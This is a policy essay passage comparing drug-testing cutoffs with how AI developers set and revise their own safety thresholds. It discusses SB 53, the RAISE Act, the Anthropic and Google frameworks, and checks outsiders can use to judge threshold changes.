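A federal employee who tests positive for codeine at 3,000 ng/mL cannot raise the cutoff to 4,000, and neither can the laboratory, the reviewing physician or the employee's manager. HHS can raise it, but it gains nothing when a particular employee passes.

An AI developer usually writes the threshold, runs many of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to change the threshold afterwards. It also bears much of the burden of a flag, such as a delayed release or filters that annoy customers. When a threshold is vague and the evidence is mixed, people who want to release a model will more easily notice flaws in a test that the model failed than in one that it passed, even if they are acting in good faith.

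Developers have good reason to be involved. They know their models and tests better than any government department does, and a threshold that only a legislature could change would soon be out of date. But they can contribute their expertise without making the final decision. In drug testing, kit makers and laboratory heads advise HHS on what their instruments can measure, and HHS sets the cutoff.

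State laws so far regulate only how companies disclose changes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to review their frameworks yearly and publish material changes. Neither law requires a company to get a regulator's approval for a new threshold or to reassess earlier models under it.

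These duties may also not cover some of the most important changes. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with SB 53, so the duty to justify a change may not apply to its voluntary policy, although it publishes a change log for that policy. Google's framework gives no scores, so the company could move an alert threshold without changing the published text.

### Judging a change from outside

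A reader can first ask whether the stated reason for a change would also have justified it if the latest result had gone the other way. The military's reason passes this check, because contaminated poppy seeds are a problem whoever tests positive. Google's also passes, because estimating harm directly would be an improvement even if it led to more flags. Anthropic gave no reason for removing cyber operations, so that change cannot pass.

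Outsiders can also check whether the company has scored past models under both the old and new rules. If a developer reassessed ten earlier models and the new rule cleared three that the old one had flagged, outsiders could look for other evidence about those three. They could also see whether the change benefited only the newest and most profitable model. HHS could make this comparison for opiates because it had kept its old results, and AI developers can go further by running new tests on old models.

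Outside evaluators can make the same comparison for a company's arguments. METR (2026) published one review of Anthropic's February risk report as METR first received it, and another that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. An appendix covers the differences, so readers can tell which objections the changes would answer.

Finally, a reader can find out who approved the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body the company created. That is more than Google discloses, but the board is still part of the company whose models the threshold applies to. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Until third parties have that role,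 a developer could ask an outside evaluator to approve a new threshold before anyone has tested the next model, so that neither of them knows which wording would clear the model.
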